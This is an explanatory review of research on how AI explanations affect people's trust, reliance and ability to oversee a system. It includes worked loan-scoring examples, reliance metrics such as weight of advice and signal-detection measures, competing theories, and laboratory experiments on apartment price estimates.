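# How explanations of AI decisions affect trust, reliance and the ability to see what a system is doing

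## What explanations show, and how trust, reliance and observability are measured

An explanation of an AI decision is anything an interface shows about why a system gave an output or how it reached it. A bank's software may list the factors that counted against a loan applicant. A hospital system may highlight the part of a scan that most influenced its diagnosis, and a chatbot may write out a justification. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that builds such displays. It exists largely because the most accurate models compute their outputs from millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons.

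Showing people why an AI system reached an answer is meant to help them accept the answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers give one group the AI's answer alone and another group the answer with an explanation, then compare the two groups. The results disagree, partly because the experiments measure different things. An explanation can improve people's opinion of a system, or make them follow it more often, without helping them notice its mistakes.

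The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret and to allow effective human oversight. Under an amendment published in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone uses include credit assessment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, has warned that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcome.

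### Explaining a refused loan

A hypothetical bank scores loan applications with a very small model that uses four factors. An average applicant gets 60 points, and the model adds or subtracts points for each factor according to how far the applicant differs from the average. The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more.

| Factor | Average applicant | This applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
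|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousand euros) | 40 | 46 | +1 | +6 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | 30 | 38 | −2 | −16 |
| Missed payments, last two years | 1 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Years in current job | 5 | 7 | +2 | +4 |

The contributions add up to −16, so the score is 60 − 16 = 44 and the bank refuses the loan. The last column is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input counted towards the output. For any linear model, meaning one that just multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the arithmetic is

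score = average score + sum over all factors of [weight × (applicant's value − average value)]

A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, because the effect of one input depends on the others. SHAP, a widely used method, handles this by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. It records how much the output changes as each input is revealed and takes the average change as that input's contribution. The contributions still add up to the difference between this output and the average one. On a photograph or scan, the designer can show the attribution as a heatmap, with colour drawn over the image. Grad-CAM, for instance, computes a heatmap from signals in a network's late layers. On text, the interface highlights words.

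Attributions are easy to misread because they depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The +6 for income comes from a comparison with the average applicant. If the bank instead compares this person with the average *successful* applicant, who earns perhaps 55,000 euros, income contributes −9. Both figures describe the same model correctly. A reader who sees +6 might well conclude that income was not the problem, although another 6,000 euros a year would have brought the score to exactly 50.

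A counterfactual explanation gives that kind of information directly, by stating a change in the input that would have changed the output. Here the bank could tell the applicant that debt payments of 35% of income, instead of 38%, would have been enough. It could also point to the higher income, or to one fewer missed payment, which would have given 54 points. Someone has to choose which of these changes to present, and the choice matters to the applicant, who can pay down a debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

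An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the training data. For a loan applicant, it might show the three past borrowers with the most similar files, two of whom defaulted. Readers do not need to understand points or weights, but they have to work out which similarities matter.

A written explanation puts the reasons into sentences, such as "We refused the application mainly because of high debt payments and recent missed payments." A simple program can produce this sentence from the table above, but a language model can produce the same sentence without access to the table, and readers can't tell the difference from the text. Language models add two more kinds of display. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer. An action trace is the record shown to the user of the steps an AI agent has taken, such as fetching the credit file, then looking up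 the employer, then computing the debt ratio.

Researchers often compare several forms of explanation on the same task. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw highlighted words, some saw a heatmap over the text, and some saw similar reviews. One group saw the AI's verdict with a *random* heatmap. This is a useful control because any effect of the random heatmap cannot come from information about the model.

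Most of these displays explain a single decision, but the four weights and the 50-point threshold explain the whole model. Anyone who has them can work out what the bank will decide for any applicant. An explanation of a whole neural network has to simplify. It might rank the factors by their average effect over thousands of applicants, but a factor ranked near the bottom can still decide a particular case.

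### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Suppose the bank replaces its small model with a network that has learned to mark down certain postcodes. The postcode decided this case, but the screen still lists debts and missed payments. A loan officer would find that list sensible, even though it is wrong. If the screen instead showed that the network took off 12 points for the postcode, the explanation would look odd, but it would tell the officer what they need to know.

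One way to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model is to change the input and see how the output changes. For example, an attribution of −10 points to a missed payment holds up if removing that missed payment raises the score by ten points. Asking readers whether the explanation makes sense tests only its plausibility.

Some experiments use explanations unrelated to how the model reached its prediction. In a study of beer and book reviews that Berger and colleagues also reanalysed, one condition paired the AI's prediction with phrases that a human expert had highlighted. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gave ChatGPT a verdict that a review was genuine or deceptive and asked it to explain why in under 50 words. Such studies can show how people respond to a convincing reason, but not whether they benefit from seeing what a model did.

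### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) ties trust to a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance to acting on that party's advice. A loan officer may distrust a scoring model but follow it because the bank counts how many files she clears in a day, while a colleague who trusts the model may still decide every case himself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people can trust a system highly because its answers match their own, without having assessed its advice.

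More trust or reliance is not always better. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, though *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes this as one common definition of a term whose meaning the literature has not settled. The definition is awkward because it makes appropriateness depend on how the case turned out. An officer who follows a model that has been right 95% of the time, on a file with nothing suspicious in it, counts as overreliant if the model is wrong in that case.

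Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. The best known goes back to Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a US Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("I am confident in the system"). A common way to score it is to reverse the distrust ratings and take the average:

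trust score = [sum of the 7 trust ratings + sum of (8 − rating) for the 5 distrust statements] / 12

The Trust in Automation questionnaire is more popular than the evidence for it warrants. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, note in its *Trust in Automation* entry (2025) that the developers tested single words, whereas the finished scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Researchers keep borrowing such questionnaires from other fields without validating them for AI, so von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on this one with 1,485 people. A systematic review of 229 experiments on explanations, in *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, found that trust measures were mostly self-reports, varied substantially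 and seldom came from standardised scales, so two papers that both report "higher trust" may have measured different things.

On the available figures, people's answers about trust predict their behaviour moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the system correlated with following its recommendations at r = 0.425. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI and about 7% in how often they used its explanations. People who drew on the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance on the system, as might be expected if they were checking its recommendations.

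Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, made a stricter comparison between reported trust and behavior. They had 360 people learn to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous with the help of a model and its SHAP chart, and then rate their trust on a five-step scale. Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms without the model's prediction. For each one, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to the AI, and they lost points for a wrong decision. The share of decisions they handed over differed substantially from the trust they had reported. The size of that gap depends partly on how the five-step ratings are converted for comparison with a share of decisions, and a person can trust a model and still prefer to decide for themselves. Still, the trust ratings were plainly a poor substitute for observing what participants did.

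### Observability

The term observability comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines such as autopilots and control-room equipment. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) objected to the habit of blaming "human error" when these systems fail. They argued that many of the systems work only because resourceful operators make up for machines that give them too little information. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Automation is observable if users can see what it is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process, and directable if they can redirect it smoothly when they recognise a need to step in.

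Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat predictability as a separate requirement from observability. For them, observability requires one party to make the relevant parts of its status visible and the other to be able to interpret them. They cite a field study in which scientists working with a robot in the desert could not see it carry out their commands, and so lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They also warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim for *sufficient* observability for the work at hand.

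For AI explanations, observability is how well a person can tell from the interface what a system is doing and why, what it will do next, and when it is wrong. It depends on the reader as well as the display. The table of loan contributions may be clear to a credit analyst but hard for the applicant to understand.

A questionnaire cannot establish it. The 19-item trust scale in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) includes the statement "The system state was always clear to me", and people may agree with that statement while being mistaken about the system's state. Testing observability takes a task with a right answer:

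- **Spotting errors.** Participants see outputs, some of them wrong, and have to pick out the wrong ones. A loan officer might get 50 past decisions for which the bank knows who later repaid.
- **Predicting outputs.** Participants study some explained decisions and then say what the model will do with new applicants. This ability is called simulatability. The score needs a baseline, since anyone can predict a model that refuses 80% of applicants with 80% success by always guessing "refused". Some researchers use a Utility score, which compares people who had explanations with people who did not.
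- **Finding a model's flaws.** The researchers train a model with a known defect, such as a dependence on the weekday of the application, and see whether participants discover it.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Anyone with the four loan weights and a calculator can predict the small model's decisions perfectly. But the weights do not show whether a particular applicant would have repaid, so an officer trying to catch a wrong refusal needs knowledge of lending that the display does not contain.

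### Measures of reliance

When the decision is a number, researchers often use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer puts the risk of default at 20%, sees that the AI puts it at 40%, and settles on 35%. She has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, and it does not show whether the advice deserved any weight.

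For yes-or-no decisions, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out the usual fractions:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions that the person changed to match the AI / decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's

Agreement with the AI can reflect coincidence as well as influence, since an officer who never looks at the screen will still agree with it much of the time. Measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer avoids this problem, but they must first answer without seeing it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. Papers do not always discuss that committing to an answer makes people think about the case first, which can itself reduce overreliance. The procedure also differs from many workplaces, where the AI's output is on the screen from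 the start.

Neither fraction takes account of who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two separate scores:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

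Explanations can affect RAIR and RSR differently, which is why the two are kept apart. Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 participants, and the review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that the explanations affected reliance on the AI but had no significant effect on self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the two scores moved in opposite directions. People who saw explanations with examples had a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than people who saw feature attributions, and an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but a single combined score could have hidden both.

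The scores leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's. If both were wrong and the explanation exposed the mistake, neither score reflects that.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, offers another way to separate good judgement from mere willingness to accept. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who supervise AI, and Berger and colleagues to people who take its advice. It needs two rates. H is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and F is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then

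d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64. The theory assumes that each answer gives the person an impression of how credible it is, and that right answers seem more credible on average, though the impressions made by right and wrong answers overlap a good deal. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average credibility of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The bias c measures how credible an answer must seem before they accept it. It is negative if they lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

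In an invented experiment, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Without explanations, people accept 64 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
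|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 74% | 80% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 92% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 20% | 5% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 50% | 80% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bias c | −0.42 | −1.24 |

Accuracy rose by six points with explanations, but people became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. d′ was 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 without explanations and 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 with them. People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and this raised accuracy because four in five answers were right. Someone who accepted every answer unread would also have scored 80%. Reporting only accuracy would therefore make the explanations look like a success.

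The gain depends as much on how often the AI is right as on the explanations. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right only half the time, explanations would lower accuracy from 65% to 57.5%. At those rates, explanations improve accuracy only when the AI is right more than two times in three. Explanations prevented 12 wrongful rejections but added 6 wrongful acceptances, so they did net harm wherever accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

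Groups with equal accuracy can also differ greatly in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A third group that accepted 64 right answers and only 4 wrong ones would score 80% too, but its d′ of 1.68 would show that it really could tell them apart. This group would agree with the AI less often (68%) than either of the others, so it would look the least successful by agreement rate. It might also score lowest on a trust questionnaire, since people who have noticed 16 mistakes have less reason to call a system reliable.

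People's first answers would show where the change came from. Suppose people start out right on 60 of the 100 cases, 48 where the AI is right and 12 where it is wrong, and never change an answer that matches the AI's. With explanations, RAIR then rises from 16 out of 32 (50%) to 28 out of 32 (88%), while RSR drops from 10 out of 12 (83%) to 4 out of 12 (33%). Berger and colleagues calculate final accuracy by adding the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's were both right, the cases where people resisted wrong advice, and the cases where they took right advice. The total is 48 + 10 + 16 = 74 without explanations and 48 + 4 + 28 = 80 with them.

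Sensitivity also has weaknesses. When researchers compute it over all cases, it includes people's own skill at the task. With the first answers just described, participants who ignored the AI completely would still get a d′ of about 0.5. Berger and colleagues avoid this by counting only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, which lowers d′ in the example from 0.97 to 0.72. When there are few errors, a small change in the count can also change d′ substantially. Had people with explanations accepted 15 wrong answers instead of 16, the 0.80 in the table would be 0.97, and the explanations would seem to have helped slightly. If someone accepts none or all of the wrong answers, z becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which is to add one half to the count and one to the total before dividing.

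*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern close to the invented one when it tested written explanations of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

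People can also reject AI advice too often. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, in medicine, misinformation and other fields, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, meaning that participants discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and rejected too much of it. Some of the rates are estimates, because three of the source studies used separate groups and switching had to be inferred from group averages. The 16 conditions with explanations, from four of the datasets, showed no clear overall pattern of higher sensitivity or greater willingness to accept the AI's answer.

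## Theories of why an explanation helps or misleads

Experiments on explanations could produce conflicting results without any of them being wrong, because an explanation can affect a decision in more than one way. Researchers use five theories of how it does so, which rest on different premises and lead to different predictions.

### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem. Their goal is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This requires the person to choose well when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. Someone who can't check an answer can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it, and neither can do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Most explanations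 describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom shows whether the answer is right, so most should fail to produce complementary performance.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall in far less time than it would take to search the maze. Now suppose the AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime within two years, and shows that age and earlier arrests counted most. The reader can't tell from this whether the prediction is right, and what the defendant will do depends partly on chance.

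Even the maze allows only a one-sided check. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit would not be enough, because the person would need the shortest path to each.

When people can check answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every right answer. A person who is 80% accurate alone would accept those answers, solve the rest unaided, and reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy.

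The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to pan the film. Feature attributions sometimes reveal an obvious error, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, since models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason, which can lead a reader to reject a correct answer.

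Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from published studies. They judged the explanation checkable in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 comparisons, 21 did not show it. In the remaining three, people also achieved it with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were out, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

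### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that people make, often without noticing, and not as an unavoidable bias. Their premises come from behavioural economics: people can rely on the AI, verify its answer or do the task alone, each option has costs in time and effort and benefits in money or success, and people take the one that seems best value. They put this in words, but a simple version of the choice between relying and verifying is an inequality. People check when

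chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × cost of a wrong decision > cost of checking

Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 10% of files, a check corrects half of its errors, and a wrong decision costs 200 euros. Checking then gains an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 euros per file. If a check takes a loan officer 20 minutes and her time is worth 45 euros an hour, it costs 15 euros and she should skip it. An explanation that shortens the check to five minutes cuts the cost to 3.75 euros, so checking is worthwhile. If the model improves until it errs on only 2% of files, the gain falls to 2 euros and even the five-minute check isn't worth her time. If the error rate stays at 10% but a wrong decision costs 400 euros, the gain rises to 20 euros and she should check even without an explanation.

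The officer who skips the check will sometimes overrely on the AI by the usual definition. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her strategy, and they consider her reliance appropriate if she can expect the AI to do better than she would.

To help, an explanation also has to take less effort to use than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't save effort. Reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, and adding up the calories of listed ingredients takes about as much as guessing the calories in the meal. If the researchers are right, explanations should reduce overreliance more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and more when the explanations are easy to read. Paying people more for correct answers should also reduce overreliance. Their maze experiments, with 731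 participants in total, supported these predictions.

Other ideas fit the same scheme. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, works by changing how much effort is involved. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform worse when information comes in a form that doesn't suit the task, because they spend effort translating it.

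The account's weakness is that it depends on the effort and benefits people perceive, so whenever someone fails to check, a defender can say that checking must not have seemed worth the effort. Experimenters can test the account only if they set the effort and benefits beforehand, for example through the size of a maze or the pay. Perception also matters because a convincing explanation may lower the officer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, leading her not to check.

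### A reason as a sign of competence

People may take the presence of a reason as a sign that its source is competent. The premises are that reasons usually come from competent people, that everyone learns this association, and that busy people respond to it without examining the reason's content. People should then agree more often with an AI that gives any reason, on wrong answers as much as on right ones. In signal detection terms, the bias c would shift towards acceptance and the sensitivity d′ would not change.

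This idea goes back to a field experiment on favours. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 adults about to use a copying machine at a New York university and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

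| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when it comes with a reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing takes effort. Popular accounts usually leave out the second claim. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, recalculated the results and found them too noisy to support even the first. The jump from 60% to 93% is based on two groups of 15 people and has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With small and large favours combined, agreement was 37.5% without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason therefore raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

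Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at copying machines and found that people do pay attention to the reason they are given. Fewer agreed when the experimenter said "I don't want to wait" than "I feel really sick", and the experiments did not reproduce the original result. They were only a partial replication because Folkes used different wording. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

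The copier experiment is therefore weak evidence for claims about AI. It also measured whether people would grant a favour, not whether they believed the person asking was competent. The account can still be right, and researchers have tested it more directly by putting empty explanations into an AI interface. If the original script theory applies to AI, empty explanations should have the strongest effect when little is at stake, which is also when the cost-benefit account predicts that people won't check.

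### What an ideal reasoner would learn

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with a reasoner who has no human limits. It knows how often each combination of evidence goes with each outcome, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove that an explanation is worth nothing to this reasoner if it already has the model's input and prediction:

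R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

R is the best average payoff anyone could get from the evidence in brackets. The proof relies on the software computing the explanation from the input and the prediction. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same file as the applicant the bank refused, and 300 of them would default. The model gives all 1,000 the same 44 points and the same four contributions. Seeing "−16 for debt payments" leaves the chance of default at 30%, so the best decision stays the same.

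The proof is sound, but each of its premises can fail in practice:

- **The reader sees everything the model saw.** An officer who sees only the score does learn something from "−16 for debt payments", namely that the applicant's debts are high.
- **The explanation contains nothing from outside.** An encyclopaedia passage about Einstein brings new evidence to the question of where he was born. The line through a maze does not, and helps only by sparing people the search.
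- **The reader knows how inputs relate to outcomes.** No loan officer knows this fully. If the screen shows that two of three similar borrowers defaulted, that may be news to her.

The theorem depends mostly on the last premise. Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the model's whole input gains nothing from the AI's *prediction*. Predictions clearly can help people, so the theorem can't show that explanations are useless. But it does imply that if people can see the input and an explanation adds no outside evidence, the explanation can help only by making up for something they don't know or can't work out.

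Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation might help some people and not others. Someone who reads loan files imperfectly may find a list of four contributions to the prediction easier to use than the file itself. Someone who understands lending well but decides carelessly can compare the explanation with what she knows to judge whether the prediction is right. Someone who doesn't know how files, predictions and outcomes are related gains nothing unless the explanation directly states something like the chance that the prediction is correct.

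Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use causal diagrams to show a similar limit. They imagine an alien who sorts news articles without understanding any human language. If the AI highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to the sports category, which helps it predict the model's output. But it still can't tell when the model is wrong, as a human reader can by noticing that the model used something irrelevant or drew a backwards conclusion. Explanations might also teach people something new. For example, in one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, partly because people who invent a stay tend to name the city and leave out the street.

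Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They argue that an explanation can also help by signalling that the model is unreliable, which might prompt a doctor to use what she knows about the patient. The disagreement is partly about what counts as verification. Fok and Weld allow for partial checks and for explanations that reveal a fatal flaw. But if every hint of unreliability counts, their claim becomes nearly true by definition. The narrower claim, that people need to be able to confirm the particular answer, is more informative but probably too strong.

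Guo and colleagues' approach lets researchers predict where explanations could help before testing them. Researchers measure how much of the available information people's decisions already reflect, and expect explanations to help only where much of it remains unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two of the experiments that Berger and colleagues also used, and the results fit this prediction. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake captured only about a fifth of the available value without explanations, and heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, the explanations contained little information that their decisions didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

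In the hotel experiment, even random heatmaps raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10, overlapping the interval for real heatmaps). This gain has little to do with information. The random highlights may have made people read more closely, or they may have made the AI look competent and so led people to agree with it more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is much better than people at the task.

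### Supervising a machine at work

The accounts so far concern people who receive one answer at a time, but an operator who supervises a robot or a drone has to decide, while it is moving, whether to step in. Christoffersen and Woods's call for observable machines applies directly to such work. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out a model of what a display should contain.

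Their argument builds on situation awareness, a term for noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Operators need all of this to judge when to intervene. Without it, they may trust the machine too much and stop monitoring it, or trust it too little and override it when it is right. The display should therefore support each part with its own level of information. For a robot that carries supplies for soldiers, the levels might look like this:

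| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Leaving the road to go around an obstacle" |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Saving time matters more than saving battery" |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty | "Arrival in 12 to 18 minutes with 30% battery" |

The levels do not depend on one another, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The reasons become useful when the operator has information that the machine lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which presents a later version of the model, describes an operator who sees that a plan respects three constraints, knows from intelligence reports that one no longer matters, and tells the machine to ignore it. Guo and colleagues also think an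 explanation can help by bringing a person's private knowledge into the decision.

Chen, Procci and colleagues expect transparency to improve the match between trust and reliability, and so make reliance more appropriate. They state explicitly that they do not expect it to increase trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, trust should fall. According to the 2018 paper, operators may also come to trust a fairly unreliable machine more when it displays its uncertainty, because it seems to know its limits. Since transparency can raise or lower trust, a questionnaire score alone can neither support nor refute the model. Simulator studies need to measure whether operators step in at the right moments.

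The model has two limits. Chen, Procci and colleagues acknowledge that reading more information can raise the operator's workload. The model also depends on the display being accurate. A planner that works from an explicit list of constraints can report its reasons faithfully, but a neural network may have no such list, and the reasons shown at the second level could then be plausible but inaccurate. Projections carry less of this risk because the operator will soon see whether the robot arrives on time.

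### What each account predicts

The theories are compatible, and several of these effects may occur in the same experiment. But the theories differ on when an explanation should help, and different results would count against each.

| Account | An explanation should help when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | it makes the answer easier to check than to work out | complementary performance that depends on explanations nobody can use to check the answer |
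| Cost and benefit | checking with it costs less than the errors it would prevent | overreliance that stays the same when checking gets much easier or errors more costly |
| Competence cue | the AI is usually right, so that agreeing more often pays | empty explanations that leave agreement unchanged |
| Information value | people have left much of the available information unused | large gains from real explanations where people already use nearly all of it |
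| Supervision | it shows the operator the machine's state, reasons and projected actions | operators who see all three levels but intervene no better |

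## Laboratory experiments on decisions from tables and text

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from experiments in which people use a table of facts or a short text to judge, for example, what an apartment sold for or whether a borrower repaid a loan. The researchers choose at random who sees an explanation, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the explanation caused the difference. To get this control, researchers accept less realistic conditions. Most participants are online workers who have little experience of the task and lose only pennies if they make a mistake, and the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong.

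Researchers also decide when participants see the AI's answer. In a one-step workflow, people see it with the case. In a two-step workflow, they give their own answer first, then see the AI's and may revise theirs. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) notes that the one-step workflow can be quicker and less tiring, but that the AI's answer can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

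### Seeing the whole model

The simplest way to explain a model is to show all of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this approach with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model of the same type as the bank's loan model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for every test apartment but one, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the model.

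The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments with feedback, they went through twelve new ones. For each, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments the model did better than the participants, so they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied it.

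The researchers chose the last two apartments to make the model fail. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high for these one-bedroom apartments, which had two and three bathrooms. People who had a model overestimated these prices compared with people who had none. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though their screens showed the weight that caused the error.

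That result depends heavily on one apartment, which the researchers invented, so it has no true price. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, although people who saw the weights made larger errors about the price. Still, the pattern appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble typical American prices.

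Two further experiments suggest a cause. In one, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, with the remaining 800 participants, some people saw a message that flagged the odd apartments as outliers, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. An analysis they had not planned in advance fits this idea, since people who saw all eight weights in the first two experiments were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

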